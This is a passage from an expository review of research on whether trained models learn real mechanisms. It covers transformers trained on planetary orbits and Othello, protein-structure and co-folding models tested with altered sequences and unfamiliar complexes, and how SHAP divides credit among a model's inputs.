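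The state of a solar system is a set of continuous numbers, so for orbits they used a version of the probe that compares distances. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the answer was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. For pairs of inputs, they then compared the distance between the network's answers with the distance between the answers of an oracle, a simple model given the true state. The two distances would have matched if the network had relied on the state, but they didn't. The network often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

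### The force test

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on gravity directly. They gave it 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits of the solar system's eight planets and fine-tuned it to predict the rest. They scaled the forces so that the strongest on each orbit was 1, which made the masses irrelevant. The network only had to predict forces that point at the Sun and weaken with the square of the distance, and it did this poorly.

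For a larger test they used 10,000 simulated systems with one planet each, and asked only for the strength of the force. They trained on 9,000 of these systems and tested on the other 1,000, from which they also revealed two true values each. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, on five random samples of the network's predictions. The right answer was Newton's F ∝ m₁m₂/r², with m₁ and m₂ for the masses and r for the distance. The search returned five different formulas, including these two:

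F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on the predictions of an oracle that, for each test case, looked up the two training cases with the most similar true states. The search returned Newton's law all five times, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The five formulas are better evidence that the network followed no simple law than that it followed five. They all came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, and a formula search can easily return something different each time when no short formula fits.

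Another worry is that the planets' masses couldn't be inferred from the positions given to the network, because a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. The two known values per test system partly make up for this, and the test on our own solar system avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion does depend on both. The search then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong.

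### Lattices, Othello and language models

Vafa and colleagues used the probe on two other problems with a known state. One was the counter on a line, which they call a lattice, with two to five positions. All the networks they trained on it learned to predict legal moves perfectly. Their probe scores were high with few positions and fell as the number rose. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, did better, scoring 0.78 and 0.92.

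The other problem was Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board. The state is the arrangement of the discs, but the network's input is only the list of moves. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. On the probe it scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

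The networks seem to have learned just enough about the board to predict legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The transformer was worse at distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves (0.46) than two boards with different ones (0.63). Telling apart boards with the same legal moves doesn't help predict a legal next move, so training did little to teach the network to do it.

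Individual probe scores should be interpreted with care, though. The probe rated an untrained transformer at least as highly as one trained on Othello, but on the new task of saying which colour had more discs, the trained one was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. Across the networks, the correlation between probe results and performance on three such tasks ranged from 0.46 to 0.97. The scores also depend on settings such as the number of fine-tuning examples. With 500 examples instead of 10, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85 and its R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58. The case that the orbit network did not find the law of gravity is stronger because the force test supports the same conclusion as the probe.

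Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet circling a sun, with the true strength of the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome". The model had to fill in the rest. Multiplying each outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives the same number every time, apart from rounding, so anyone who thought of gravity could finish the task quickly. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the formulas fitted to them contained the distance. These models had certainly read about Newton's law, so the test was whether they would recognise a case of it without being told. It covered only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three, so it is weak evidence about what language models can do now.

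### How design choices led to Kepler or Newton

The transformer might have missed the law because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that a few changes to the setup were enough to get a network that computes forces.

Liu and colleagues started with the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each bin, like any token, by a list of numbers called an embedding, which is random at the start of training. At first, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. To test how well the network released by Vafa and colleagues had learned this, they used a linear probe, which checks whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers matches a known quantity. When they used the probe to predict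 each bin's position from its embedding, the R² was about 0.86. In the network's map of space, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points.

Liu and colleagues then measured what a good map requires, using small networks trained on simple waves. With V bins and D training tokens, they found

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, adding more data helped less and less, but cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

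Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" because a network can't calculate an inverse-square force without the distance. That seems too strong, since the network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999 and so must have encoded location precisely somewhere. They acknowledge that it might encode the map in a form that a weighted sum would miss.

Vafa and colleagues had tried the obvious remedy, giving the network plain coordinates instead of bins, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. To forecast a whole orbit, the network has to use its own predictions as inputs for the next ones, so small errors build up. In their simulations, the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this buildup because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during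 training but kept the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates beat bins at every dataset size they tried.

They did this on simpler data than the original, with one planet per system and a sun that never moved. The resulting network predicted well, but it worked like Kepler, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing it. To get a Newtonian network they also had to shorten the context length, the number of past positions that the network can use. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

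r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun. The first two terms on the right carry the planet on in a straight line at constant speed, and the last is the effect of the sun's pull. Two past positions are therefore enough for a network that can calculate the pull.

Liu and colleagues trained networks with context lengths of 2 and 100, then used linear probes to look for Newtonian and Keplerian quantities inside them. The Newtonian quantities were the strength of the force and its two components. The Keplerian quantities were the lengths of the ellipse's axes and a vector that gives the ellipse's direction and elongation. The table shows the approximate R² for each.

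| Context length | Force (Newton) | Ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves 10 per cent of the variation unexplained, 100 times the 0.1 per cent left by an R² of 0.999. As the context length grew from 2 to 100, the networks became steadily more Keplerian.

The Newtonian network was less accurate than the Keplerian one. Longer contexts gave lower prediction errors, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects a force calculated from two points more than an ellipse fitted to many. A team that chose the context length by accuracy on held-out orbits would have kept the Keplerian network and missed the Newtonian one.

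So the law came from some fairly general assumptions rather than from accuracy: nearby places are similar, small errors should not grow, and the future depends on the recent past. Earlier researchers had built in much more. Vafa and colleagues point to 2023 work in which Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, but with a network that already contained Newton's laws of motion. Still, Liu and colleagues picked a context length of 2 because they knew what kind of equation they were looking for. Somebody studying an unknown system would not know the right number, and would choose the wrong one if they went by accuracy.

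The Newtonian result is also narrower than Newton's law. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the network could not learn from the data how the force depends on the sun's mass. A linear probe shows that someone can read the force out of the network, but not whether the network would use it on a new task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method only works for people who already know what to look for.

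### Whether fine-tuning hid the law

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the network already contained the physics and that the original test destroyed it by fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, fitting only a weighted sum of its internal numbers to the force. On systems outside the range of the training data, this readout recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning.

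They also found that during fine-tuning, the network's deeper layers lost information about quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and came to depend on constants such as mass. This would explain why three of the five formulas that Vafa and colleagues found contain a mass but no distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tried several methods on a simulated supernova, which their networks had predicted poorly. The fine-tuned versions still scored highly on internal energy because they had learned it during the test.

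This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't fully overturn the original result. A correlation of 0.90 corresponds to an R² of about 0.81, which is closer to the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues got with a long context than to the 0.999 they got with a short one. The force is a function of the planet's position, so any network that represents positions well may allow a rough readout of the force. Vafa and colleagues had also anticipated this kind of test. They pointed out that many quantities may be readable from a network at once, and that a readout can't show which of them the network uses.

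Internò and colleagues tested whether the network contained information about the force, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether it relied on that information when learning a new task. The Vafa result is still a warning for scientists, who often adapt a large pretrained network by fine-tuning it on a little data of their own. But it is no longer safe to say that the network had learned only unrelated rules of thumb.

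*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives another reason to be careful about fine-tuning. Park trained transformers on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. A network trained on seven kinds of question developed an internal world map. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by fine-tuning on one kind of question at a time. When the network learned the new cities from questions about angles, it could also use them in the other kinds of question, but when it learned them from distances, it could use them only for distances. So a network can have a good map and still fail to use it for new material, depending on which task the researchers choose for fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues varied their made-up tasks considerably but did not test for this.

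### From simulated planets to real science

Unlike most scientific data, the simulated orbits had no measurement noise, were plentiful, and all followed a single short law. If a network doesn't find the law under these conditions, good predictions are little reason to expect it to find a more complicated one in messier data. But the network had only one task, which Kepler's method is enough to do, and that makes the failure less worrying.

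Liu's blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, makes this second point. People can predict where a thrown ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and a network that continues ellipses has a good model of how planets move. If several models predict equally well, the data give no reason to prefer Newton's. Liu suggests training on more varied problems, because continuing an ellipse fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover that as well as elliptical orbits. An advantage of this remedy is that nobody needs to know the law in advance.

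Park's experiments give it some support. Networks trained on a single kind of question about the cities ended up with different internal maps. Networks trained on two or three kinds had much more similar ones, even when their training had no kind of question in common. This shows that varied tasks narrow down what a network learns, at least in a small artificial world, but not that they would narrow it down to the right law in physics.

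Other simulated systems have given mixed results, so the orbit network isn't typical of everything transformers do with physics. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on oscillators that used the matrix exponential, as a physicist would. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that large models of fluids can represent swirling motion as a single direction in their internal activity, and that researchers can strengthen or suppress the swirling in a model's predictions by adding or subtracting that direction. Models trained on video, by contrast, spread information about motion over many dimensions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) concludes that whether a model has compact physical variables depends on what it was trained on and for what purpose.

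The probe is hard to use in real science because someone must first specify the correct state, which Vafa and colleagues list as a limitation. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa proposes testing training methods on problems with known answers. If a method does well there, scientists can have more confidence in it where the answer is unknown. The proposal is sensible, but that confidence depends on how similar the two problems are, and Liu and colleagues' results show that even changing the context length can alter what a network learns.

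The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* uses the orbit experiment to argue that a transformer trained on recordings from the brain's motor cortex might predict the activity of neurons very well without showing what the circuit computes. The warning is fair, since good predictions would not rule this out. But nobody knows whether anything as simple as the law of gravity governs the motor cortex, and without a known law to compare the model against, neuroscientists could not run the force test.

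## What protein and drug-binding models have and have not learned

Researchers can't run the force test on a protein model because nobody has a short formula that turns a protein's sequence into its shape. But chemists know what some changes to a protein should do. For example, filling a pocket with bulky groups should leave no room for the molecule that used to sit there. Researchers have used such changes to test whether AlphaFold and the drug-binding models that followed it rely on physics or on resemblance to their training data.

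### What AlphaFold takes in and puts out

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version of AlphaFold that won the CASP contest in 2020. The program takes a protein's amino acid sequence, searches databases for related sequences, many from other species, and lines them up position by position in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. It can also use the known structures of up to four related proteins, called templates. It returns the positions of the protein's atoms, with scores that estimate how accurate those positions are.

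The alignment is useful because amino acids that touch tend to evolve together. If a mutation makes one larger, a mutation that makes its neighbour smaller may restore the fit. So when two positions in the alignment keep changing together, they probably touch in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. A program can predict these contacts from the alignment without calculating forces.

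A real protein chain folds without an alignment. Forces between its atoms and the surrounding water push it towards a shape with low free energy, which a physical system at constant temperature and pressure tends to minimise. AlphaFold predicts only the final shape, so explaining how and why the chain folds remains a separate problem. Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, say that AlphaFold's success leaves open which principles determine a protein's structure. They also cite earlier evidence that the intermediate structures in such programs don't follow the path a protein takes as it folds.

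AlphaFold could still be using some physics to reach the final shape. Khire and colleagues describe two views. In the first, the network matches the sequence to a known fold and then makes small geometric corrections. In the second, it has learned something like an energy function, which scores how well a sequence suits a shape. Both views could be partly true.

Khire and colleagues studied OpenFold, an open-source reproduction of AlphaFold, using 552 proteins. At each of the 48 layers in its main block, they used a linear probe to estimate the distances between amino acids in the final structure. The probe's R² rose from 0.50 to 0.83 over the first 18 layers, stayed almost flat until layer 33, and then climbed to 0.93. They also checked whether the distances obeyed the triangle inequality, under which no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. Violations fell in two episodes,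 which might be two rounds of correction, although randomly shuffled errors produced a similar pattern. This is progress in explaining the model, but the triangle inequality holds for any solid object, so a network could obey it without representing any chemistry.

### The argument that AlphaFold learned an energy function

Before AlphaFold, programs such as Rosetta predicted a protein's structure by searching for the shape with the lowest energy, which they calculated with a function that scientists had designed by hand. This was difficult because the true energy is hard to approximate and the number of possible shapes is astronomical. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold had learned a good energy function and needed the alignment only for the search. In their proposal, the alignment gives AlphaFold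 a rough starting shape close enough to the right one, and the later layers adjust it to lower its energy. They used "energy" loosely, for any score that is best near the true structure.

To test this, they took 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, but no alignment. They also removed the decoy's sequence and most of its side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another, so that AlphaFold could not match the two sequences. They scored each decoy by multiplying AlphaFold's two confidence scores by the similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output.

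For the average protein, the rank correlation between this score and the decoy's true quality was 0.925, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta's energy function and 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for the task. But AlphaFold's own predictions for these proteins were poor when it had neither an alignment nor a template. Their average TM-score was 0.408, on a scale from 0 to 1 where anything above 0.5 usually means the same overall fold. AlphaFold could therefore identify good structures that it could not find by itself. It also outperformed the other ranking methods on a new set of proteins, using decoys from the 2020 CASP contest.

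This is good evidence that AlphaFold contains information about which sequences suit which shapes, beyond what it gets from an alignment. It is weaker evidence that AlphaFold has learned the physics of folding, because all the sequences belonged to real proteins with known structures. A score could rank those proteins' decoys well and still fail on a sequence that doesn't fold. Roney and Ovchinnikov also found that AlphaFold became overconfident in a decoy whose sequence closely matched the target's, so they removed the decoy's sequence.

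### Mutating up to 40 per cent of a protein

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 (2024) on sequences that should not fold properly. They used 200 proteins whose structures were released after the model's training data ended: 100 single chains and 100 complexes of several chains. Half of each group had a relative in the training data.

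They replaced 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70 per cent of each protein's amino acids. They chose replacements to do as much damage as possible, such as a large amino acid that attracts water in place of a small one that repels it, and favoured the middle of the sequence, which is more likely to form the protein's core. They compared AlphaFold 3's prediction for each altered protein with its prediction for the unaltered one to see whether the prediction changed.

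Predicted folds changed surprisingly little when researchers altered the protein sequences. With 40 per cent of the amino acids replaced, single chains on average kept the same predicted fold, as did over 40 per cent of the complexes. Most single chains also kept their predicted fold when the researchers deleted 10 per cent of the sequence. AlphaFold 3's average confidence fell from 0.73 with 5 per cent of the amino acids replaced to 0.62 with 20 per cent replaced, still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a high-confidence prediction.

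Nobody made these mutants in a laboratory, so some may fold better than expected. Natural proteins that differ in 40 per cent of their amino acids often share a fold, but natural selection has removed the mutations that would have destroyed it. Feldman and colleagues chose mutations that they expected to destroy the fold, so it is unlikely that most of the 200 proteins would keep theirs. They also tested 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch between two folds, and concentrated the mutations in the regions that cause the switch. The predictions still stayed close to the original fold until the researchers had replaced 40 per cent of the sequence. An abstract for the Lorne Proteins Conference (2026) reports that AlphaFold's prediction of one such fold over the other can sometimes be reduced to a linear classifier, a weighted sum with a cut-off.

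Feldman and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 relies heavily on memorized structures. But its predictions were just as insensitive to mutation for proteins with no relative in the training data as for other proteins, which fits poorly with that explanation. This result doesn't rule out memorization, since a protein can resemble a known structure without having a similar sequence. Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 was more confident when its training data contained a similar structure, with a correlation of 0.39 for single chains. That needn't be a fault, because a model should be more confident on familiar structures if it is more accurate on them.

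The alignment may explain much of the insensitivity. A database search with a mutated sequence still finds many of the original protein's relatives, and their coevolution still points to the original fold. When Feldman and colleagues built new alignments for the mutants, the predictions changed slightly less than before. *Limitations of the refolding pipeline for de novo protein design* likewise found that AlphaFold 2 with alignments was very poor at detecting mutated sequences. ESMFold, a program that reads a single sequence without an alignment, was much more sensitive, and its predictions changed sharply between 20 and 40 per cent. But it is less accurate overall, and nobody knows whether its changed predictions are right.

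This makes the mutation results compatible with Roney and Ovchinnikov's, since they removed the alignment. AlphaFold may be fairly good at scoring how well a sequence suits a shape, but still produce the familiar fold when the alignment points to it. Feldman and colleagues list this effect as one of several possible causes. Another is that the training data consist almost entirely of stable natural proteins, so the model had few examples of what a damaging mutation does.

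RPI (2026), an American university, reports a similar pattern in work by its biologist George Makhatadze. AlphaFold 2 and the similar RoseTTAFold2 predicted physically implausible structures for altered sequences, while programs that use a single sequence as input made fewer such errors. Both kinds did badly on amino acids that can gain or lose a proton, and every program overestimated its own accuracy.

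### Removing the binding site

Many drugs work by binding to a protein, so chemists want to know where the binding molecule, called a ligand, will sit and in what position, which they call its pose. Older docking programs take a known protein structure, try the ligand in many poses, and score each with an approximate formula for the physical forces. A co-folding model such as AlphaFold 3 instead starts from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula and predicts the structure of both together.

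Chemists usually count a predicted pose as correct if its atoms are on average within 2 ångströms of their true positions, measured by root-mean-square deviation. On PoseBusters, a popular benchmark, AlphaFold 3 got about 81 per cent of poses right, and over 93 per cent when given the location of the binding site. AutoDock Vina, a standard docking program, got about 60 per cent when also given the location. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) cite these figures in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* and ask whether such accuracy comes from physics.

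Masters and colleagues started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the binding pocket help to hold it. The researchers made three altered versions of the protein's sequence, each changing the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. The first replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes the side chains that hold ATP. The second replaced them all with phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, to fill the pocket. The third replaced each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity. They gave these sequences to four co-folding models: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. To check what should happen, they ran physical simulations of ATP entering and leaving each pocket.

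| Binding site | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | Where the co-folding models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 | In the pocket, in all four models |
| All glycine | 0.42 | In nearly the same pose, in all four |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | In or near the pocket, entirely inside it in two models |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 | In the original pocket, with little change of pose |

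The models were clearly wrong in the last two cases, and some of their structures had overlapping atoms. The glycine case is much weaker evidence, because ATP still bound 42 per cent of the time in the simulations. Three of the models also kept the ligand in place in a second protein, MEK1, whose structure was not in their training data.

Masters and colleagues then made the same three changes to 285 complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the poses it had predicted correctly stayed the same. Among predictions with confidence above 80 out of 100, 78 per cent were correct for the unaltered proteins, and 42 to 52 per cent still had the original pose after the changes. So AlphaFold 3 responds to the binding site, but far too little.

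Changing the ligand gave mixed results. Glucose binds to one enzyme through hydrogen bonds, and Masters and colleagues blocked these one at a time by adding methyl groups. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of its pocket, while Boltz-1 barely moved it. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their own simulations, the probability of binding was 0.81 with one methyl group and 0.06 with two, so Chai-1 seems to have moved the glucose out too early.

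One possible defence of the models is that they learn from complexes in which the ligand binds. Their task is to find the best place for a ligand, and the old pocket might be the best of several bad places. This would justify some of the poses, but not the overlapping atoms or the high confidence. Masters and colleagues suspect that the alignment contributes here too, because a search with a few altered amino acids will probably return the same related sequences and templates as before.

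### How accuracy falls away from the training data

If co-folding models depend on resemblance, they should do worse on complexes unlike those in their training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. They compared AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix on 2,600 complexes released after September 2021, when the models' training data ended.

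For each complex, they looked for the most similar one in the training data. They measured similarity by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that the two complexes have in common by the overlap of their ligands in shape and chemical features. For example, two complexes that share 90 per cent of the pocket and have a ligand overlap of 60 per cent score 54 out of 100. A prediction counted as a success if the pose was within 2 ångströms and the distances between ligand and protein were accurate.

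All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. IPT's *Co-Folding Models*, a trade-press article, gives a success rate of about 20 per cent for the most novel poses. *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, notes that the success rates of 80 to 90 per cent reported in most co-folding papers hold only when similarity is above about 80.

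Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder by running a docking program that was given the protein's true shape. It did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, so the physics of the unfamiliar cases was not unusually difficult. Chemists could not dock this way in practice, because they would first need the experimental structure of the complex. On the familiar cases, a crude method that copied the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex did almost as well as AlphaFold 3. The models mostly failed on new poses in pockets that were effectively in their training data, so finding the pocket was not the main problem.

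Ordinary benchmarks hide this weakness. Developers usually train on structures from before a certain date and test on later ones, but laboratories keep publishing structures that resemble old ones. In PoseBusters, 87 per cent of the complexes have a similarity above 50 to the training data. A team that chooses a model by its PoseBusters score therefore has little reason to prefer one that works on new chemistry.

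More training data and added physical rules have so far not made these models more accurate on unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-2 had almost two more years of training data than Boltz-1, including over 25,000 more structures, but was no better on them. Boltz-1x adds physical rules that steer atoms away from impossible positions as the model builds a structure. This removed most overlaps between atoms and similar errors, but a physically possible pose can still be wrong, and accuracy stayed the same. It still fell as complexes became less similar to the training data.

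Training on more structures of drug-like molecules bound to many different proteins may help. The models did better on molecules that appear in many different proteins, such as the helper molecules that enzymes use, but most drug-like molecules appear in very few. *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that only about 100,000 known structures of proteins with their ligands are available for training.

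### The test on a coronavirus protein

The best evidence in favour of co-folding comes from a real drug project. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tests co-folding models on the macrodomain (Mac1), a part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein that might be a target for antiviral drugs. The team had unpublished X-ray structures of Mac1 with 551 different ligands, so the models could not have trained on them. Of these structures, 489 were clear enough to serve as a reference.

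AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each predicted about 70 per cent of the poses correctly, and Boltz-2 predicted 53 per cent. DOCK3.7, a physics-based docking program, predicted 40 per cent, even though it started from an experimental structure of the protein. Docking results depend heavily on the starting structure, and Kim and colleagues used only one, so trying several might have narrowed the gap.

Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between AlphaFold 3's errors and how similar a ligand was to those in its training data. This result and that of Škrinjar and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared only the ligands, and every case involved the same pocket. Up to 326 of their structures of this protein with other ligands were already public before the models' training cutoff, and most of the new ligands belonged to four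 chemical families. The test shows that co-folding can place new molecules in a well-studied pocket, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about new pockets.

AlphaFold 3 also got many ligand poses right even when it got the protein's shape wrong. Some ligands make a loop of the protein swing open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 missed this in all 20 cases. It predicted another change, a twist in the protein's backbone, in only 4 of 19 cases. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn particular patterns of interaction, such as where a certain chemical group usually sits, rather than the underlying physics.

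Predicting a molecule's pose is a different task from predicting whether it binds at all. To test whether methods could do the latter, Kim and colleagues used molecules from three earlier projects, in which chemists had searched huge libraries by docking and then tested some of the candidates in the laboratory. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

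| Target protein | Molecules tested | Binders | DOCK3.7 | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 506 | 201 | 79% | 56% | 84% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 247 | 77% | 61% | 68% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | 71% | 46% | 71% |

AlphaFold 3's confidence score was close to useless here, which isn't very surprising because it estimates the accuracy of a pose and wasn't designed to measure binding. Boltz-2's separate component for predicting binding strength roughly matched docking overall. Kim and colleagues think docking had an advantage because it had selected the molecules, but docking is also about 10,000 times faster. They suggest using docking to find new ligands and co-folding to work out how known ones bind.

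### Using a predicted structure to find a mechanism

A biologist could reply that none of this matters much for explanation, because a model can help people find an explanation without containing one. A predicted structure shows which parts of a protein are close together, and biologists often start from that when explaining the protein's function.

For example, biologists knew several proteins that sperm need to fertilise an egg, but not how they work together. *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates* (Deneke, Blaha and colleagues, 2024) used a version of AlphaFold for complexes of several proteins to look for missing partners. It predicted that a protein called Tmem81 joins two known ones, Izumo1 and Spaca6, on the surface of the sperm. The researchers then showed that male zebrafish and mice need Tmem81 to be fertile, and that the three proteins interact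 in zebrafish sperm. Together, the three form the site that binds Bouncer, a protein on the zebrafish egg, which provides a mechanism for how the sperm recognises the egg.

AlphaFold predicted which proteins touch, and experiments turned that prediction into an explanation. It didn't matter here why the prediction was right, because the experiments would have exposed a wrong one. The blog post on co-folding recommends using predicted poses in the same way. Chemists have many ways to test whether a molecule binds but few that show where, and most of those few work better with a hypothesis to test.

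The reply is sound for explanations of what proteins do, but not of how they fold. It depends on someone doing the experiments, and on wrong predictions being rare enough that testing predictions is worthwhile.

### When missing physics matters for drug discovery

Missing physics matters least when the protein is natural and stable, its pocket is well studied, and the new molecules resemble old ones. Much drug development is like this. Once chemists have a molecule that binds, they make hundreds of variants and want to know how each one sits in the pocket. The co-folding models beat docking in the macrodomain project, which is an example of such work. However, Škrinjar and colleagues found cases in which a small chemical change altered the true pose but the models still predicted the familiar one.

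It matters more for a new target or a new kind of molecule, where accuracy is lowest. According to the same blog post, developers of co-folding models tend to think most drug discovery involves familiar cases, while many people in drug discovery think most of the effort goes into new targets.

Models can also fail on familiar proteins when a drug binds away from the main pocket, at what chemists call an allosteric site. The blog post describes a study by Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca of 16 proteins with known ligands at both kinds of site, and repeats part of it with Boltz-1. The model placed most of the main-pocket ligands correctly but missed most of the allosteric ones by more than 10 ångströms, often because it put them in the main pocket. These structures were probably in its training data, but most known ligands of these proteins bind in the main pocket, and that pattern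 seems to have outweighed the exceptions.

Mutations are another risk, because tumours and viruses can become resistant to a drug through a mutation in its binding site. A model whose predictions barely change when all the amino acids in the site are changed is unlikely to be reliable about a single mutation. Masters and colleagues recommend checking important predictions with physical simulations or experiments. These checks are most useful when a prediction depends on a change the training data don't cover, because the model's own confidence is then little help in spotting errors.

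## Extracting explanations from trained models

A model that predicts well has learned some pattern in its data, even if the pattern is not the mechanism. Scientists who work out what the pattern is may learn something nobody had noticed. They usually collect data on a phenomenon, train an accurate model on the data, explain the model's predictions, and treat the explanation as a hypothesis about the phenomenon. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, calls explaining the model a proximate aim and understanding the phenomenon the ultimate aim in science.

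Researchers make an assumption at each step. In collecting data, they assume that the data include the inputs that matter. A model of crop yields with no data on magnesium can't show that magnesium matters, and may attribute its effect to rainfall. In training a model, they assume that it is accurate because of a pattern that holds in the world, not a quirk like the scanner mark in the X-rays. In explaining the predictions, they assume that the explanation describes the model correctly. In turning the explanation into a hypothesis, they assume that whatever drives the model's output could also drive the phenomenon.

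Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, gives the example of a network that reads heart recordings and decides which of two diseases a patient has. An attribution method highlights the parts of the recording that the network relied on, and cardiologists compare these with the parts they would have looked at themselves. If the two differ, the network may have found something that cardiologists missed. Mengaldo says explicitly that this works only if the highlighting is accurate, reproducible and understandable to specialists, and that it assumes the network is causal and has learned something real.

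That last assumption is a big one, because scientists often want to find out whether a pattern is causal. Mengaldo accepts that the pattern may be a spurious correlation and could mislead them.

### How SHAP divides the credit

Most of the papers Rawal and colleagues found that used this procedure relied on SHAP. SHAP adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

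Suppose a model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease from two test results, A and B. Its output is 0.1 with neither result, 0.4 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.7 with both. How much each result adds depends on which comes first:

- If A comes first, it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.4 and so adds 0.3. B then raises it from 0.4 to 0.7, which also adds 0.3.
- If B comes first, it raises the output from 0.1 to 0.2 and so adds 0.1. A then raises it from 0.2 to 0.7, which adds 0.5.

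SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders. A gets (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4, and B gets (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. These add up to 0.6, the whole difference between 0.1 and 0.7.

For a model with n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the output when the model has only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Thirty inputs have more than a billion possible sets, so programs usually estimate the credit from a sample. Rawal and colleagues give a default of 500 extra model runs per explained prediction.

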